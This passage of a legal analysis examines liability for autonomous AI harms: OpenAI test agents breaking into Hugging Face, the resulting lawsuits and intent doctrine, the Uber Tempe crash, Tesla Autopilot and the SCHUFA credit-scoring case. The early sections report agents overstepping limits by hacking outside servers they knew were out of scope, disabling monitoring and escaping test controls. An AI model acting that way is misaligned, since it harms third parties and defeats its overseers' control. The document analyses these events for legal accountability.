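The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered that question in August 2026. Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can order goods from Amazon for its user, and Amazon had told the company to keep the assistant off its site. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that a lower court blocked the assistant, but the appeals court lifted the block because Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers. 杨 (2026) explains the reasoning in *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑*, an article in China's *Science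 and Technology Daily*. The assistant runs in the user's own browser and sends screenshots to Perplexity, which sends back guidance. Perplexity's computers never contact Amazon's, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the site.

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) concludes that under this law a person always does the accessing, and that the difficulty is identifying which person. In the Hugging Face case it would most likely be OpenAI, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own test and no customer was directing them. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the ruling is little help with access that nobody wanted, because it concerned a temporary order and Perplexity's users did want to shop at Amazon.

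The main obstacle is therefore the word "intentionally". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), an article for the news site CyberScoop, quotes the Justice Department's instructions to its lawyers. To show intent, they must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, why it was unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have been aware of the access at the time. Four advocacy groups suing five AI companies allege in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that OpenAI discovered the break-in only days later.

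The agents produced text that would be damning if a person had written it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit that has sued OpenAI, cites METR's finding that some agents' reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". Another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A court could use these words to prove OpenAI's state of mind only if it attributed the agents' apparent knowledge to the company.

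Treating a model's beliefs as its company's would have odd results. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. Techdirt points out that Anthropic had told some of those models that everything around them was simulated, which was untrue because of a configuration error. Under that rule, Anthropic could plead a mistake of fact and OpenAI could not, although staff at both companies were equally unaware of what was happening. A developer could then protect itself by telling every agent that the outside world was not real.

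### Reckless about the damage

In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think another part of the Act is more promising for prosecutors. It covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, in an environment that still had one link to the outside. Cohen and colleagues argue that a prosecutor could call this reckless disregard of a known risk.

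The argument seems to overlook which part of the offence the recklessness applies to. The Act's main offences combine different states of mind:

| Offence | State of mind about the entry | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional access | None specified |
| Fraud | Knowing access | Intent to defraud |
| Sending harmful code | Knowing transmission | Intentional damage |
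| Damage through access | Intentional access | Reckless damage |

OpenAI could be reckless about damage if it ran a badly guarded test, but a prosecutor charging the last of these offences would still have to prove that somebody meant to get in.

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues rely on have the same limit, which is that somebody intended the entry, though not the harm. OpenAI's staff, as far as anyone has shown, intended neither. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and took down part of the early internet. He had not directed the program after releasing it or meant to cause the damage, but he had written it to enter other people's computers, and a court upheld his conviction. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a software update that Porsche had meant to send but that accidentally damaged a car.

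Cohen and colleagues also advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, since a documented risk analysis can be a good defence against a charge of recklessness. The record can also help the prosecution, because recklessness requires awareness of a risk and a memo describing the risk proves that awareness. The memo protects the company only if the precautions it lists were reasonable and somebody took them.

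In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to access a computer illegally. The order can't change what prosecutors have to prove. Victims can also sue under the Act, but only over a violation of it, so they face the same problem of proving intention.

### "AI agent" and "OpenAI employee"

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested to a Senate hearing that autumn that people take any of the long reports on the incident and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

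The exercise is persuasive about the conduct, which would obviously be criminal if people had done it. But calling the agents employees also assumes that they have minds, which is the one thing missing from a prosecutor's case. Under the rule that convicted the New York Central railroad, a court can attribute an employee's knowledge and purposes to the employer. If the agents are described as employees, a line from a log reads as a thought that the law could attribute to the company.

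Even then, the confession might not be attributed to the company, because that requires the employees to have meant at least partly to benefit it. Suppose 700 trainees broke into another firm to find out how their employer was marking their exam. The employer would say that they were cheating for their own sake. A prosecutor would say that they were doing their assigned task far too eagerly, and that an employer can be liable even for staff who disobey orders. The prosecutor might well win, but the employer could seriously contest the point.

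Ohm's exercise works better as a criticism of the statute. If 700 people had broken in, several of them would probably be facing trial, and perhaps their employer too. A company that gives the same work to software removes the risk of trial without making anyone's servers safer, which is the loophole Ayres and Balkin wanted to close.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told CyberScoop that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it now stands. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports similar doubts among legal experts, who noted that there was no evidence the companies had designed their models to break into other networks.

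### When a surprise becomes knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI and cybersecurity, argues that only the first company whose agents broke into somebody's network could say it did not know they might. After a second, third and fourth incident, Kajunju told Johnson, a further break-in is "at a minimum knowing".

There have been many incidents since. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs allege that agents from various companies tried to hack the digital library of a university in New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They say the companies went from investigating dozens of such events to thousands. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts 80 known incidents of "loss of control", though Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that the press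 report giving the figure does not list them.

Knowing that something can happen is still different from knowing that it is happening. Suppose each test carries a 1% chance that an agent will break into an outsider's computer. A company that runs one test is aware of a risk and may be reckless, but under the *Model Penal Code* it causes a break-in knowingly only if it is practically certain that one will result. If the company runs 500 tests, the chance of at least one break-in is about 99.3%, so it can be practically certain that somebody will be harmed. But a construction firm that builds enough towers can be just as certain that a worker will fall, and few people would say that the firm knowingly injured him. Courts ask instead whether the firm took proper precautions.

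Kajunju therefore seems right about recklessness but too optimistic about knowledge. The argument would also not be enough for the federal offence of obtaining information, which requires intentional access.

LASST's complaint alleges that OpenAI took a compromised part of the test system offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. If that is true, OpenAI had just seen these agents get past its controls, and it knew much more than a company that had only read about another company's agents doing so. It still might not have expected them to attack Hugging Face. But if its staff deliberately avoided finding out what the agents were doing after 7 July, a court could treat that as wilful blindness and so as knowledge.

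### A guilty company with no guilty employee

Some courts would combine what different employees of an AI company knew. One engineer might know that the safeguards are off, another that the sealed environment has a gap, and a third that the agents have been misbehaving. Together they know that a break-in is a serious danger, so a court could find the company reckless even if no single engineer was. But the court could not combine their knowledge to find an intention to break in, because knowing part of a risk does not mean wanting the break-in to happen.

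A court could instead treat the software as one of the company's agents and attribute the software's apparent purpose to the company. The Supreme Court's practical reason in the New York Central case, that punishing individuals had not worked, would support this, because a break-in by AI agents may leave no individual to punish. But the railroad's managers were people who could be guilty themselves. American courts also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. So under the present Act, a company probably cannot be guilty of this offence if no human in it had the intent.

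The answer would change if an employee had noticed the agents on Hugging Face's servers and chosen to let them finish. That decision could supply the intention, and the company could be guilty through the employee in the ordinary way. As in *Quoine*, this gives companies a reason not to watch their software too closely. Prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over the break-ins by mid-October 2026, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

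### A chatbot that answers for itself

Civil claims often require only carelessness. Tucker reports that Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared the AI companies to someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could. Nelson was not sure that the models are quite that dangerous, but he thought the comparison was a decent way to look at the problem.

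A company might reply that a tiger has an owner, while an autonomous AI system acts for itself. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot dispute in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the same website said the airline did not give the reduction after travel.

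The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline had to take reasonable care that the website was accurate, whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The claim did not require proof that anyone at the airline knew what the chatbot had said, because it was for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which somebody reasonably relied.

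The decision is a good answer to the idea that software can take the blame in place of its owner, but it is less useful for deciding when the owner is at fault. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot was also doing the job Air Canada had given it, answering customers' questions, whereas OpenAI had never given its agents the job of entering Hugging Face's servers.

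### What California's statute bars

California has enacted a similar rule. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as Assembly Bill 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not assert that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI includes machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy, which is broad enough to cover both an airline's chatbot and OpenAI's agents.

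The section expressly preserves other defences, so a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, meaning their share of the blame. Suppose a caterer uses an AI agent to fill its calendar, and the agent gets into a rival's booking system and deletes a wedding booking worth $20,000. If the rival sues, the caterer can't say that the agent did it alone. But it could try to show that the couple had already cancelled, so the deletion cost the rival nothing. It could argue that nobody had reason to expect a calendar program to do this. It could also show that the developer had seen the same behaviour in testing and not warned its customers, and ask the jury to put most of the fault on the developer.

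The more a system does by itself, the more easily a defendant can argue that its actions were unforeseeable. This is close to the argument the legislature wanted to exclude, except that a plaintiff can answer a claim about foreseeability with evidence. Kajunju's point about repeated incidents is much stronger here than in a criminal trial, because the plaintiff has to show only that a sensible company would have foreseen such a break-in.

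The section also creates no new claim, and plaintiffs must still prove everything they otherwise would. If a law requires knowledge, OpenAI can say that the plaintiff has not proved it, which is strictly a denial rather than a defence. A plaintiff could reply that "none of us knew" amounts to saying that the AI acted autonomously, and the words "may not assert" give this reply some support. But a legislature that wanted courts to presume knowledge would probably have said so. This disagreement could decide LASST's case.

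### Two suits over the same attack

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing others to access them, and that it took data and introduced harmful code. The California law's wording on causing access fits a company that sets agents running better than the federal Act does. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI did so knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST alleges OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and did not rein them in.

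LASST said in a public statement that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). If the agents were employees acting in the course of their work, this would be settled law. Because they are software, LASST has to establish it, relying mainly on section 1714.46.

Another difficulty for LASST is that nobody broke into its computers. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face the obvious potential plaintiff and said LASST went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting. LASST therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, a California statute that allows claims over unlawful business practices, and had to show its own injury. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury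 from a doctors' association in 2023. But section 1714.46 concerns harm that AI caused "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI could argue that LASST's staff chose to spend their time that way. LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorization, whether directly or through AI agents. It is not asking for damages.

The State of California sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November, claiming public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), its complaint also uses the word "knowingly", but to allege that OpenAI developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state does not have to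 show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in as it happened. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bonta rejected the idea "that we can pass off the blame to machines" at a press conference.

A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with something everybody is entitled to, such as clean water or safe streets. Liability usually requires some fault, though carelessness can be enough. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about lead paint, a California appeal court required proof that the manufacturers knew of the danger when they promoted the paint. If a court applies that standard to OpenAI, the state will need evidence of what the company knew about its models before July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state relies partly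 on OpenAI's early October report that agents had disabled monitoring, and on research the company published a month later. This later evidence may help to show that the danger continues, but it is of little use in showing what OpenAI knew in July.

The state must also explain how an attack on one company harmed the public. It alleges a risk to critical infrastructure and other institutions, and *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that people should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. A judge might find this too speculative, although later incidents at other organisations make it less so.

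The claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety avoids most of these problems because it concerns what the company told people and doesn't depend on the agents' autonomy. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state only has to show that the statements were likely to deceive people, even if OpenAI believed them.

| Claim | Plaintiff | State of mind to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the computer crime law, through the Unfair Competition Law | LASST | Knowingly accessing the systems or causing access |
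| Public nuisance | California | Some fault, possibly knowledge of the danger |
| Misleading the public, under the Unfair Competition Law | California | None |

The state also has more to gain, because it is asking for civil penalties, an order that OpenAI change its practices, and any profits OpenAI made from the practices the state calls risky. Hugging Face, whose servers the agents entered, is not a party to either suit, so it would not receive damages.

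OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit" but accepts that the attack was serious. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the state appears to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. These steps may persuade a judge that a court order is unnecessary. The argument about other labs is a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, but it is riskier for OpenAI, because if every major lab had identified the problem before July, the company would find it harder to claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

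### What Congress could change

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to "AI agent operators", according to Mills. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) also thinks Congress may need to act, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. Bailey is less sure that an amendment would help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

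Naming operators in the Act would change little by itself, because OpenAI is already a legal person whom prosecutors could charge. The difficulty is its state of mind. If an operator still had to intend the access, a case like this one would probably end the same way. If recklessness were enough, prosecutors could concentrate on the reduced safeguards, the gap in the sealed environment and the decision to resume testing on 7 July.

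Congress could meet Bailey's objection by making it an offence to recklessly cause unauthorized access by any automated means, without mentioning AI. It would cover a self-copying program like Morris's as well as a team of agents. It would also cover security researchers who lose control of a hacking tool they are testing, so Congress would have to decide how much care is enough. A researcher with one laptop can't afford the precautions that OpenAI can, and a standard written for OpenAI might stop much useful work.

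## The Uber test car in Tempe: blame for the person at the wheel

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, had an obvious defendant, whereas nobody at OpenAI was close enough to the Hugging Face break-in to be one. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo test car running Uber's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat. She was a human on the loop, in the terms used earlier, and the only person prosecutors charged over the death.

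### Five and a half seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was doing about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then reclassified her repeatedly.

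| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
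| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. The software did not detect her movement because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so each time it treated her as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough to show movement, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them.

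The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent stops, so it had programmed the software to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no warning during that second. If the software could not then prevent a crash within its braking limit, it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

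The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on and its sensors working perfectly, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

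### A television show and an empty seat

Vasquez's personal phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time.

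Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no interaction. Her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to the show through an earpiece, which Uber allowed, and that the phone near the console was her work phone. Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?* points out that this does not fully explain why she kept looking down.

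The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all of them on an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from inside the cars, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

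Uber had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record problems. It removed the second person in autumn 2017. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) reports that leaders were then demanding that staff "crush miles", and that the change worried the people who trained operators. Uber says cost was not a factor. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to restore the second operator.

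The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine closely because it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Google had seen the problem in 2013, when it let employees commute in self-driving cars if they agreed to watch the road. Some typed on their phones, others fell asleep, and Google ended the trial within weeks.

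The Board's conclusion about Vasquez is compatible with its analysis of how badly people supervise automation, because a lapse can be both predictable and the immediate cause of a crash. Visual Expert, a website critical of the investigation, argues that the two contradict each other. The Board does not assign legal fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil damages cases. Still, most readers will take "probable cause" and "contributing" as a ranking of blame that puts the person who had the last chance to act above the company that designed her job.

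### One company cleared, one employee charged

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they asked neighbouring Yavapai County to decide on charges. Its county attorney, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Polk (2019) gave no reasons but recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. WTVR's *Uber death leaves questions about self-driving car liability unanswered* (2019) notes that Polk may have thought Uber blameless or found no law that covered its conduct.

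The law was an obstacle to prosecuting Uber. Under the federal rule from the New York Central case, a court could have attributed Vasquez's carelessness to the company, but Arizona's statute on corporate crime is narrower. For most felonies, it requires that directors or a senior manager took part in the offence or recklessly tolerated it. Miller's email might have helped to show that managers knew of the danger. But a prosecutor would also have had to prove that the managers' decisions caused the death, even though Vasquez had broken a rule against using phones, which she had learned in training.

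A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian* quotes the Maricopa County attorney, Allister Adel, who presented the case as one of distracted driving. Vasquez pleaded not guilty. Her lawyers asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury, arguing that it had not heard enough about Uber's part in the crash. They said a detective had testified that he never really considered how automation affects a backup driver.

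On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The original charge carried at least a year in prison. ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* adds that the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

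Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, whereas negligent homicide requires only criminal negligence. Vasquez therefore admitted to a more blameworthy state of mind than the original charge required. But endangerment does not require that the defendant caused a death, so no jury had to decide how much Uber's design had contributed to this one.

Marshall reports in *Why Wasn't Uber Charged in a Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash?* that Uber settled with Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms just over a week after the crash. The law professor Ryan Calo told Marshall that Uber would have faced the public, not just the family, in a criminal case, which might have examined what it means to build faulty technology.

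### The human part that is meant to fail

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how someone in Vasquez's position, with limited control over an automated system, can absorb the blame when it fails. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human.

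Elish developed the idea from two earlier accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained out. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that it was closed. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

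The operators' decision made the accident much worse, and newspapers blamed human error. But the operators had received the wrong information in the control room, and managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly without the usual computer protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One of them wrongly pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The two control sticks also moved independently, so neither pilot could feel that the other was doing the opposite. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all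 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

Both groups of operators made real mistakes, whereas a scapegoat may have done nothing wrong. People who scapegoat someone also usually know they are doing it, but a moral crumple zone can arise unintentionally from how a system divides up the work. For example, under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed. The Uber car also recorded no sensor or system faults on its last trip, and its software did what Uber had designed it to do.

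Not every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. The accidents also became public only after months of investigation, whereas in Tempe the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault.

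### Paid to watch the road

Vasquez fits Elish's idea less well than the pilots do. The pilots were trying to save the plane while the computer gave them misleading signals. Vasquez had a clear view, a working brake pedal and at least three weeks of training, which included dummies that moved like people crossing the road. Her job was mostly to watch. A lifeguard who watches a film while a swimmer drowns is at fault, even if the pool should have had two lifeguards. Automation complacency explains why Vasquez's attention would drift, but she went further by starting a television show before setting off.

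However, Uber was also to blame. Even with Vasquez looking down, Herzberg would probably have survived if Volvo's emergency braking had been on. A second person in the car might have seen Herzberg, or told Vasquez to put the phone away. An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg that night too, even with Uber's design unchanged. But Uber was running 40 cars in Arizona on up to eight shifts a day, and in less than a year its infrequent checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Sooner or later, another operator would probably have been looking down when the software failed.

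Uber also had far more ways than Vasquez to prevent the crash. By the time it resumed testing nine months later, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, put a second person back in each car, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the operator looked away. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber might not have been able to finish some of these improvements by March 2018, but it could have kept a second person in each car, as it had until a few months earlier. Uber therefore seems at least as much to blame for the death as Vasquez, although only she got a criminal record.

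In a civil trial, proving that Vasquez was careless would have helped Herzberg's family recover damages from Uber, because employers are liable for their employees' carelessness at work. In criminal law, her carelessness gave the state someone other than Uber to prosecute.

### A customer at the wheel

The driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* was a customer, so his carelessness reduced what the company owed. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, which can steer and control speed but requires the driver to keep watching. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* recounts that he dropped his phone, reached down for it and ran a stop sign at 65 mph. His car pushed a parked Chevrolet into Naibel Benavides Leon, who died, and Dillon Angulo, who was severely injured. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians.

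The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. In August 2025, a federal jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

The jury set compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's third came to about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla did not have to pay the share of about $86 million assigned to McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately. If McGee had been testing the car as a Tesla employee, the company would normally have been liable for his share as well.

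Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and says the court should not require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

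That argument confuses how much the company contributed to the harm, which the percentages measure, with how badly it behaved, which punitive damages depend on. A company could contribute a third of the fault and still have behaved outrageously. The foundation's claim that Tesla did nothing reprehensible is stronger, since Tesla did tell drivers to pay attention. The jury evidently thought a warning was not enough when the company could predict that people would ignore it. On that reasoning, Uber's rule against phones would not have been much of a defence either.

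### When the driver's seat is empty

Robotaxis now carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no one meets the usual conditions for being responsible. Removing the driver does not have to create such a gap, because a legislature can decide in advance who will be held responsible.

Under a 2021 Arizona statute, the automated driving system counts as the driver for traffic offences, but any citation goes to the person or company that registered to operate the car. In California, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026, Californian police have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which goes to the state's motor vehicle regulator but is not a fine.

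An injured person in the United States can sue the company that runs the car for negligence, or the car's manufacturer for a defective product. In California, section 1714.46 prevents either company from arguing that the car caused the harm autonomously. With no driver to share the fault, the companies are likely to bear more of it, though a pedestrian who crossed carelessly may still recover less. The victim may need expensive experts to show what was wrong with the software.

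Britain has simplified compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, much of which is not yet in force, will protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an approved car drives itself, though that person must still take over when the car signals them to. The protection would not have covered Vasquez, because a car that needs constant watching does not qualify as self-driving under the Act.

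Criminal law is still much better at punishing what people do than at punishing bad car design. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise settled with her, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine because its employees had sent federal regulators a report that left out the dragging.

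## The SCHUFA credit score: when a human's approval counts

Vasquez's presence in the Uber car gave prosecutors someone to charge. Involving a person in a bank's loan decisions can have a different legal effect, because EU law is stricter about refusals made by software alone. A lender may therefore want an employee to approve every refusal, even if the employee hardly looks at it. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited the legal effect of such approvals in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

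### The rule against decisions by computer alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's examples are online recruitment without human involvement and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The article is worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions, but the CJEU treats it as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects.

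A company may still let software decide if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

If one click by an employee meant that a decision was no longer "solely" automated, any company could easily avoid the article. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 therefore require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. If an employee routinely applies the computer's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated under the guidelines.

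A Dutch court had to decide the same question in a case about Uber drivers. Turki (2026) recounts in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that four drivers lost their accounts after Uber's software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that people had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the drivers. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

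### One company with the score, another with the signature

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered the case of a woman identified only as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA calculates a person's score by placing them in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will repay about as reliably as the others have. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries that she said were wrong.

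SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but said that the factors it used and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

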